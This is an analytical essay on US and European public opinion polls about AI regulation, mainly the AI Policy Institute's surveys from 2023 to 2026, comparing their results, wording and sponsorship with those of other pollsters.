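On December 8, 2023, negotiators for the European Parliament and the EU's member governments agreed on the main terms of the AI Act, the first broad law on AI from a major Western power. Lima, Gil Gasiola and colleagues (2026) explain in *Do Citizens Agree with the EU AI Act?* that the Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. The Act bans a few uses, places strict duties on risky ones such as screening job applicants, and leaves most others alone.

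A late dispute concerned foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build many products. In *Polling Shows Europeans Want Legal Requirements for AI Development*, ControlAI, which campaigns for stricter rules, accused France, Germany and large technology companies of lobbying aggressively on the issue. It reported that a YouGov survey of more than 1,000 adults in each of France, Germany, Spain and Italy found decisive support for covering these models.

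AIPI polled 1,222 Americans five days after the deal. AIPI told respondents about the Act's tiers and its testing requirements for "foundational" models before asking whether the EU should pass it. 48% said it should and 13% said it should not. AIPI described this as support "by nearly a 4:1 margin", which is correct, at 3.7 to one, but leaves out the 39% who took neither side.

The large number of undecided answers is unsurprising, since the Act is a foreign law. Even in Germany, where the Act applies, 72% of people in a Forsa poll of 1,001 had never heard of it, according to The Decoder. Most of the Americans in AIPI's poll probably first learned of the Act from AIPI's description.

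AIPI reported that more people, 64%, thought the United States needed similar regulation that would impose testing requirements on powerful models and put safety before speed. In July, 65% had wanted developers to demonstrate that advanced models were safe before release, when asked a question that did not mention Europe. The European example seems not to have increased support for testing, so the result is weak evidence that Americans wanted what AIPI's headline called "EU-style" regulation. The Act also contains bans, paperwork and fines, which may be less popular than testing.

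The table gives the other main policy results from December 13. AIPI reported the opposing share for only one of them.

| Proposal or view | Agree | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| The government should restrict what companies can do when training AI models | 75% | Not stated |
| The US leads in technology, so it should lead in setting rules for AI | 73% | Not stated |
| Test all AI models before release to make sure they can't help create biological weapons | 67% | Not stated |
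| Create an emergency capacity to shut down the riskiest AI research | 64% | 16% |
| Make scientists who experiment on dangerous viruses follow oversight protocols | 83% | Not stated |
| Prevent funders from paying for experiments that make viruses more dangerous | 81% | Not stated |

The emergency power drew much more support than July's legally enforced pause, which 49% had supported. Unlike a pause, an emergency power imposes no restrictions until someone uses it. AIPI's wording also limited the power to cases where a shutdown "is deemed necessary", which makes it hard to oppose. The wording left open who would decide this, which a real bill would have to specify.

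AIPI asked about AI and biological weapons alongside questions about laboratory research on viruses, which the federal government was then reviewing. Rules for virus experiments had about 15 points more support than testing AI models. The pandemic may have made the danger from laboratories more familiar to voters. The AI proposal was also very broad, since "all AI models" would include spam filters and photo editors unrelated to biology.

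AIPI also asked about a scandal at *Sports Illustrated*, which had published product reviews under the names of invented reporters with AI-generated portraits. AIPI described the practice as using AI-generated articles and reporter profiles, although the magazine's publisher said that a contractor had supplied the articles and assured it that people wrote them. Of the voters polled, 84% called the practice unethical and 80% wanted it to be illegal, but only 65% supported the much milder remedy of making companies disclose and watermark AI content. Many of those who favored a ban were therefore probably expressing disapproval rather than a settled view on policy.

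### How the press used the polls

POLITICO gave AIPI's results the most attention in these weeks. AIPI shared the November 20–21 poll with POLITICO's newsletter before publication, an arrangement that gives the outlet an exclusive and the pollster a prominent first report. Robertson went beyond AIPI's case by linking to the crosstabs, reporting the weak support for banning AI in political ads and noting that 15% to 20% of respondents chose "don't know" on most questions that allowed it.

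Robertson was less careful in writing that the more Americans learn about AI, "the more worried they are". The evidence was a remark by Colson, based on Pew Research Center polling, that awareness and skepticism had both risen over several years. Both could have risen without one causing the other. AI Impacts found that across surveys, college-educated respondents tended to be somewhat more optimistic about AI and less concerned, which suggests the opposite of Robertson's claim.

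A week later, on December 6, Colson told Steven Overly, the host of the podcast POLITICO Tech, that fear of AI's destructive potential was bipartisan. He argued that the polls should prompt regulators to act (POLITICO, *What the public really thinks about AI*, 2023).

In July 2024, TIME also ran an exclusive on an AIPI poll from late June. It reported that three quarters of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a careful, controlled approach to AI over racing to build extremely powerful systems first. The article repeated AIPI's July 2023 figures on slowing AI and on an accidental catastrophe without giving their date.

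## How the results compare with other polls and with later repeats

In July 2023, AIPI asked the same 1,001 voters about the speed of AI development in three ways, and the share who favored a slower pace ranged from 62% to 82%. AI Impacts recorded the wording of the questions.

| Wording | Slower | Other side | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We should go slowly and deliberately" or "We should speed up development" (after brief arguments) | 82% | 8% | 10% |
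| "We should slow down the development and deployment of artificial intelligence" or "We should more quickly develop and deploy artificial intelligence" | 72% | 12% | 16% |
| Whether it would be good for AI progress to be "stopped or significantly slowed" | 62% agree | 26% disagree | 12% |

In its launch release, the AI Policy Institute gave the second result as 72% to 8%. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, a summary of research by the Sentience Institute, repeated those figures. In the first question, 8% chose to speed up, so AIPI may have mixed up the two results.

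The first question made a slow pace sound attractive. Few people object to acting deliberately, and a voter could choose that answer without wanting AI companies to change anything. Support was ten points lower on the second question, which described an actual slowdown, and another ten points lower on the third, which mentioned stopping AI progress altogether. Opposition also more than doubled on the third question, probably because voters content with the current pace could disagree with the statement without asking for anything faster. On the other two questions, those voters had to pick a side or give no opinion.

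Support for slowing AI development depended heavily on whether respondents could choose the current pace, and it was lower when they could. Public First, a research company, found in March 2023 that 33% wanted to slow development, 39% wanted to continue at about the same pace and 11% wanted to accelerate. In the Sentience Institute's 2023 survey, 49% thought development was too fast, 30% thought the pace was fine and 2.5% thought it was too slow. Few Americans in any of these polls wanted faster development.

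### Other pollsters in 2023

Several other polls asked about the same topics as AIPI's. Pew Research Center (2023) began surveying 11,201 members of its randomly recruited panel ten days after AIPI's first wave ended. Monmouth University polled by phone in January. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research group, surveyed 2,444 adults online in April, and Data for Progress, a progressive polling organization, surveyed likely voters in March and September. AI Impacts warns that Rethink Priorities, Data for Progress and Public First may have agendas, but does not say this about Pew, Monmouth or YouGov's own polls.

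| Topic | AIPI | Other pollsters |
|---|---|---|
| A pause in AI development or research | 49% for, 25% against | YouGov: 56–58% for, 19–23% against; Rethink Priorities: 51% for, 25% against |
| A federal agency to regulate AI | 56% for, 14% against | Monmouth: 55% for, 41% against; Data for Progress: 62% for, 27% against; Public First: 50% for, 23% against |
| Making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | 70% agree, 11% disagree | YouGov: 55% agree, 18% disagree; Rethink Priorities: 59% agree, 26% disagree |
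| Feelings about AI | 62% more concerned, 21% more excited | Pew Research Center: 52% more concerned, 10% more excited |

Support for a pause was lowest in AIPI's poll, which is evidence against its respondents being unusually keen to restrain AI. But AIPI also asked about the most drastic pause, one enforced by law, while YouGov asked about a six-month pause on only "some kinds" of development. YouGov's polls also suggest how much a one-sided argument can raise support. In early April, 69% supported a six-month pause after reading a message in favor of one. In a follow-up about a week later, with some questions modified, 58% did.

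AIPI reported that supporters of a federal AI agency outnumbered opponents by more than three to one. Monmouth found nearly the same support but almost three times the opposition, because only 4% of its respondents gave no view, compared with 30% of AIPI's. If undecided voters lean against an agency when an interviewer presses them, the public was much more evenly divided than in AIPI's poll. However, Rethink Priorities found 70% in favor of FDA-style regulation by a federal agency and 21% against, so polls with few undecided respondents do not always show a close result.

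The extinction result is harder to explain. Many AI researchers and executives signed the statement, a one-sentence warning from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, in May 2023. YouGov asked American adults about it in June and AIPI's sample of voters in July. Agreement was 15 points higher in AIPI's poll, a gap too large to be due to chance. Voters may differ from adults in general, or AIPI's other questions about AI risk may have influenced the answers.

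Ipsos' *Most Americans want tech companies to commit to AI safeguards* (2023) reports a poll of 1,000 adults from July 24, days after the White House announced voluntary safety commitments by AI companies. In that poll, 71% wanted Congress to make the commitments law, and 48% trusted the companies to keep them. In AIPI's poll, 82% said technology executives couldn't be trusted to regulate themselves. Differences between the questions may explain why more people expressed trust in Ipsos' poll. Ipsos asked about keeping a published promise, which is narrower than regulating an industry. Survey respondents also tend to agree with whatever statement they read, and Ipsos' statement expressed trust, while AIPI's expressed distrust.

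### How much voters cared

A voter can support a policy in a poll without caring much about it. AI Impacts reported that under 1% of people considered AI the top political issue, citing Gallup's question about the country's most important problem. In a Fox News poll that spring, AI ranked 13th of 16 issues by level of concern, even though 56% said they were concerned about it. Rethink Priorities found that 71% worried only a little or not at all in their daily lives about AI's negative effects.

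Polls devoted to AI give a different impression. In AIPI's May 3 survey, 74% called AI regulation extremely or somewhat important. That doesn't contradict Gallup's result, since people can call many things important when a pollster mentions them. As late as June 2024, AIPI was still acknowledging in its releases that AI was "less salient as a political issue than other topics".

By June 2026, 74% of likely voters told AIPI that AI would become a more important political issue. They were predicting politics in general, not saying what would decide their own vote. Two independent polls give better evidence of growing concern. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up from 56% in April 2025. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, found that opposition to new data centers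 in people's own area rose from 49% to 61% between two surveys about four months apart. Jobs and data centers affect people more directly than the catastrophes AIPI chose to focus on.

### Questions AIPI repeated

AIPI's May 3 survey, most likely from 2024, repeated many of its 2023 questions. AIPI called its July 2023 poll its first, so the May survey is unlikely to be earlier than that, and its 4.9-point margin of error is similar to those of AIPI's other polls from May and June 2024. The survey was weighted to the 2020 election, but this doesn't show which year it is from, because AIPI still used that election in January 2025.

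| Question | 2023, by YouGov | May 3, by AIPI |
|---|---|---|
| It would be good if AI progress stopped or slowed significantly | 62% agree, 26% disagree | 50% agree, 33% disagree |
| Technology executives can't be trusted to regulate the industry | 82% agree, 13% disagree | 73% agree, 14% disagree |
| I feel afraid of AI | 55% agree, 39% disagree | 53% agree, 39% disagree |
| Should powerful models be open source? | 23% yes, 47% no | 15% yes, 56% no |
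| Should the US restrict Chinese companies' access to its cloud computing? | 73% yes, 9% no | 61% yes, 10% no |
| Keep AI from bad actors, or bring its benefits to everyone? | 65% bad actors, 22% benefits | 66% bad actors, 19% benefits |

Chance alone could produce differences of about six points between these polls, so the changes in opinion on executives, open-source models, cloud access and stopping AI are too large to dismiss as sampling noise. But they don't form a simple trend, since voters became less inclined to stop AI and more opposed to open-source models, while their fear of AI barely changed.

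The change of pollster prevents a firm conclusion about any of these shifts. If people on AIPI's later panels are more likely to answer "don't know" than people on YouGov's, support for a policy will fall even if nobody changes their mind. This could explain the cloud result, where opposition hardly moved while the share of undecided answers rose from 18% to 30%. It can't explain the result on open models, where the undecided share was steady and opposition grew, but the panels could have differed in other ways, and AIPI may have changed the wording.

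AIPI ran both the January 2024 poll and the May 3 survey, so comparing them avoids most of this problem. The share of respondents who agreed that AI progress should stop or significantly slow fell from 56% to 50%. That drop is small enough to be due to chance, so there is no firm evidence that agreement declined after the change of pollster.

The party results in the May 3 survey also look unusual. 76% of Republicans wanted AI progress stopped or significantly slowed, compared with 43% of Democrats. AIPI's 2023 releases had emphasized agreement between the parties, and in its later polls the parties were again close on most questions about regulation. An unusual group of Republican respondents could have distorted the overall figures.

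Other pollsters repeated questions more consistently in 2023 and found little change. YouGov measured support for a six-month pause at 58% in April, 56% in June and 58% in August. Data for Progress found 62% in favor of a federal agency and 27% opposed in both March and September.

AIPI's longest series measures feelings about AI. The share of people more concerned than excited was 62% in July 2023, 58% on May 3 and 50% in January 2025, according to the AI Policy Institute's *AIPI Toplines* (2025). It was 56% in June 2026. Concern outweighed excitement each time, but the pollster, population and wording changed over the series, so the rises and falls are weak evidence of changes in public opinion.

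### Superhuman AI and regulation in 2025 and 2026

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, commissioned a survey of 2,000 adults in the fall of 2025. According to its report, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 64% thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it, and 5% wanted developers to proceed as quickly as possible.

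The 64% is almost the same as the 63% who supported regulation to prevent or delay superintelligence in September 2023, but this is weak evidence about whether opinion changed, because the 64% combines people who would accept superhuman AI under certain conditions with people who would never accept it. In the institute's question about "expert-level" AI, which separated these groups, 40% wanted a halt until such systems are proven safe and 17% wanted nobody to build them at all. This supports reading AIPI's 2023 results as showing wider support for delay than for a permanent ban.

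Bryson Gillette ran the survey. Its report, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), describes all the respondents as "randomly selected", although the firm reached them through text messages and a panel. Even if the firm selected people at random from the panel, the panel itself may not be a random sample of the country.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 65% of 1,330 adult citizens from a randomly recruited panel thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, while 26% thought it had done about the right amount and 8% too much. "Too little" was the answer of 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans. The overall share rose to 68% in the center's June–July survey, but that increase could be due to chance.

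In AIPI's October 2023 poll, 75% of respondents wanted the government to do more. The dates and populations differ, but the Annenberg results suggest that an opt-in panel can be roughly accurate on this question.

In its June 2026 poll, AIPI asked likely voters to compare three approaches to advanced AI, two at a time. The approaches were mandatory safety and security standards, a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, and no regulation of the systems themselves, with users responsible for illegal use. AIPI had asked about similar pairs in January 2025.

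| Choice | January 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 73% standards, 7% no regulation | 78% standards, 8% no regulation |
| Mandatory standards or a ban | 58% standards, 20% ban | 66% standards, 21% ban |
| A ban or no regulation | 48% ban, 18% no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |

Support for a ban depended on the alternative. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% supported a ban, but only 21% did when it was mandatory standards, so most of the 63% opposed an unregulated industry and would have preferred something milder than a ban. A poll that offered only the two extremes would not have shown this. AIPI found the same pattern for local data centers, where support for a ban fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative included AI safety rules.

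The 15-point rise in support for a ban over no regulation came almost entirely from a fall in the share of people who were unsure, from 34% to 20%. Some people may have formed a view as AI became more prominent. But AIPI described the 2026 sample as likely voters and the earlier one only as respondents, and likely voters may be more willing to give an opinion.

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) says that it paired each option with its strongest objection, but this overstates how severe the test was for its main question. The question offered competing policies rather than arguments against each one. In the January 2025 version, the description of mandatory standards mentioned preventing bioweapons and cyberattacks but no cost to innovation, and the description of no regulation mentioned no benefit, such as faster medical research. AIPI's summary of the 2026 options describes them in a similar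 way.

AIPI also asked about federal oversight in eight wordings, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. Support was lowest for national security testing of the most capable models, but it still exceeded opposition by 36 points. Support reached 86% for a guaranteed "off switch" on the most powerful systems, but AIPI asked respondents to agree or disagree with a statement, and few people would reject a safety device that appears to have no drawbacks.

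### Chips and competition with China

Days later, AIPI polled 1,023 likely voters on three bills in Congress and published the results in *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* (2026). The AI OVERWATCH Act, which would strengthen congressional oversight of advanced chip exports, had 66% support and 13% opposition. The MATCH Act, which would press allies to adopt American controls on chipmaking equipment, had 63% support and 14% opposition. The Chip Security Act, which would require exporters to add security checks and report when they suspect chips have been diverted to banned buyers, had 60% support and 15% opposition.

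These results measure support for chip export controls more directly than anything AIPI published in 2023. Republicans supported all three bills more than Democrats did, by 18 points on the MATCH Act. But few voters are likely to have known the bills beforehand, so most were judging short descriptions. AIPI also found that 64% wanted to restrict chip sales "when national security requires it", but that wording is hard to oppose because it assumes the restriction is necessary.

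Voters were more divided when a pollster stated a downside of caution. Public First asked people to choose between staying at the technological frontier and developing technology responsibly, even if responsible development let countries like China take the lead. Staying at the frontier got 43% and responsible development got 35%. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, similarly found that the threat of China taking the lead softened support for restrictions, although 66% preferred policies that limit rapid development.

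AIPI got a different answer in its June 2024 poll, which offered voters a different choice. TIME reported that 50% wanted the United States to use its lead to stop any country from building powerful AI, by enforcing safety restrictions and testing, while 23% wanted it to build such systems as fast as possible to outpace China. Voters could choose AIPI's cautious option and still keep American influence over China, whereas Public First's cautious option meant giving up the lead. Colson's 2023 claim that voters were not concerned about falling behind China is therefore too broad.

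### The case against sponsored polls

*Polling as Propaganda*, by the technology policy think tank ITIF, sets out common objections to polls by advocacy groups. It criticizes a survey by Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, not AIPI's polls. ITIF accused the firm of offering false choices, using emotive language before measuring opinion, and highlighting the most alarming results. It is sensible to check AIPI's work for the same problems.

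The clearest example of loaded context is AIPI's poll of May 18, 2024. Respondents watched demonstrations of a new OpenAI model and read about the departures of safety researchers, including a complaint that the company had put products ahead of safety. AIPI then reported that 52% viewed OpenAI unfavorably, while majorities viewed Microsoft and Google favorably. AIPI disclosed what it had shown people, but the comparison is weak evidence of the companies' ordinary reputations because the material was only about OpenAI. In another release, AIPI contrasted Elon Musk's "vision" of managing catastrophic risks with investor Marc Andreessen's hands-off approach. If respondents saw those names, some may have been judging the men rather than their approaches.

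A sponsor can also influence how public opinion appears by choosing what to ask. AIPI's launch release emphasized distrust of technology executives. Ipsos asked about both industry and government in June 2023. It found that 83% of respondents did not trust AI developers to act responsibly, and 72% did not trust the federal government to regulate AI. The second result complicates the case for regulation, because people may want rules but doubt that the government can write good ones.

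AIPI's polls also support lobbying. The AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026) reports a January survey of competitive congressional races. It quotes the head of government affairs at the AI Policy Network, Colson's lobbying group, who cites the results as a reason for legislation "now". This gives AIPI an interest in finding large majorities, though it doesn't make any particular percentage wrong.

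Another objection is that many respondents invent an opinion when asked. In Pew's August 2023 survey, only 33% had heard or read a lot about AI. AI Impacts points to two polls that asked for the chance of human extinction from AI within roughly a century. The median answer was 1% in Public First's poll and 15% in the other. Public First offered a list of answers that included several low values, which may have encouraged low answers.

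Broad attitudes seem firmer than such estimates. The Annenberg center interviewed 1,241 people in both of its 2026 surveys and measured the correlation between their answers, which is 1 when people keep the same relative positions and near 0 when the answers are unrelated. The correlation was 0.64 for AI's expected impact on the country and 0.55 for local data centers. The answers were more consistent than chance would produce, but many people still changed theirs within months. The center did not report the correlation for its question on regulation.

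Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) argue in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* that extreme rhetoric and sensational coverage distort public understanding of AI. If they are right, even an accurate poll could record the effects of a media panic. The timing gives them some support, since the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in late 2022 to 52% the next summer. But in a 2018 survey by GovAI, a research group on AI governance, 83% of respondents already agreed that AI needed careful management.

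The University of Maryland's "public consultation" surveys are the best answer to complaints about one-sided wording. Researchers brief respondents on a proposal and show them arguments for and against it, which experts on both sides have reviewed. In the 2024 questionnaire, they told respondents that some concerns about AI were "long term or hypothetical" (Program for Public Consultation, 2024).

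The Program for Public Consultation's *Nine Major Proposals for Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that 81% of 3,610 registered voters wanted AI programs that make important decisions about people's lives to pass a test before use. A new federal agency had 74% support, well above the 56% in AIPI's July 2023 poll. The program's follow-up, *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), reports 79% support for testing. Between 59% and 69% found the arguments against the rules on decision-making AI convincing, but 77% to 84% found the arguments in favor convincing, so many people evidently accepted that regulation has costs and still wanted it.

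The Maryland questions on testing concern AI that makes decisions in areas such as hiring, banking and health care, so they are better evidence of support for testing in general than for AIPI's proposals on the most advanced models. In the 2024 survey, 77% favored an international agency to monitor and inspect large-scale AI, which is closer to those proposals. The Maryland surveys also draw on opt-in panels, including Cint, the supplier AIPI used in 2026, so they can't resolve doubts about who joins such panels. The Pew and Annenberg results do more to resolve those doubts, but only for broad questions about concern and regulation.

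In 2024 California legislators debated SB 1047, a bill to impose safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. AIPI worked with opponents of the bill on what its headline called a "collaborative poll", which found that supporters outnumbered opponents 2.5 to 1. Having a critic help write the questions addresses the complaint about wording more directly than AIPI's usual practice, which is to write both sides' arguments itself.
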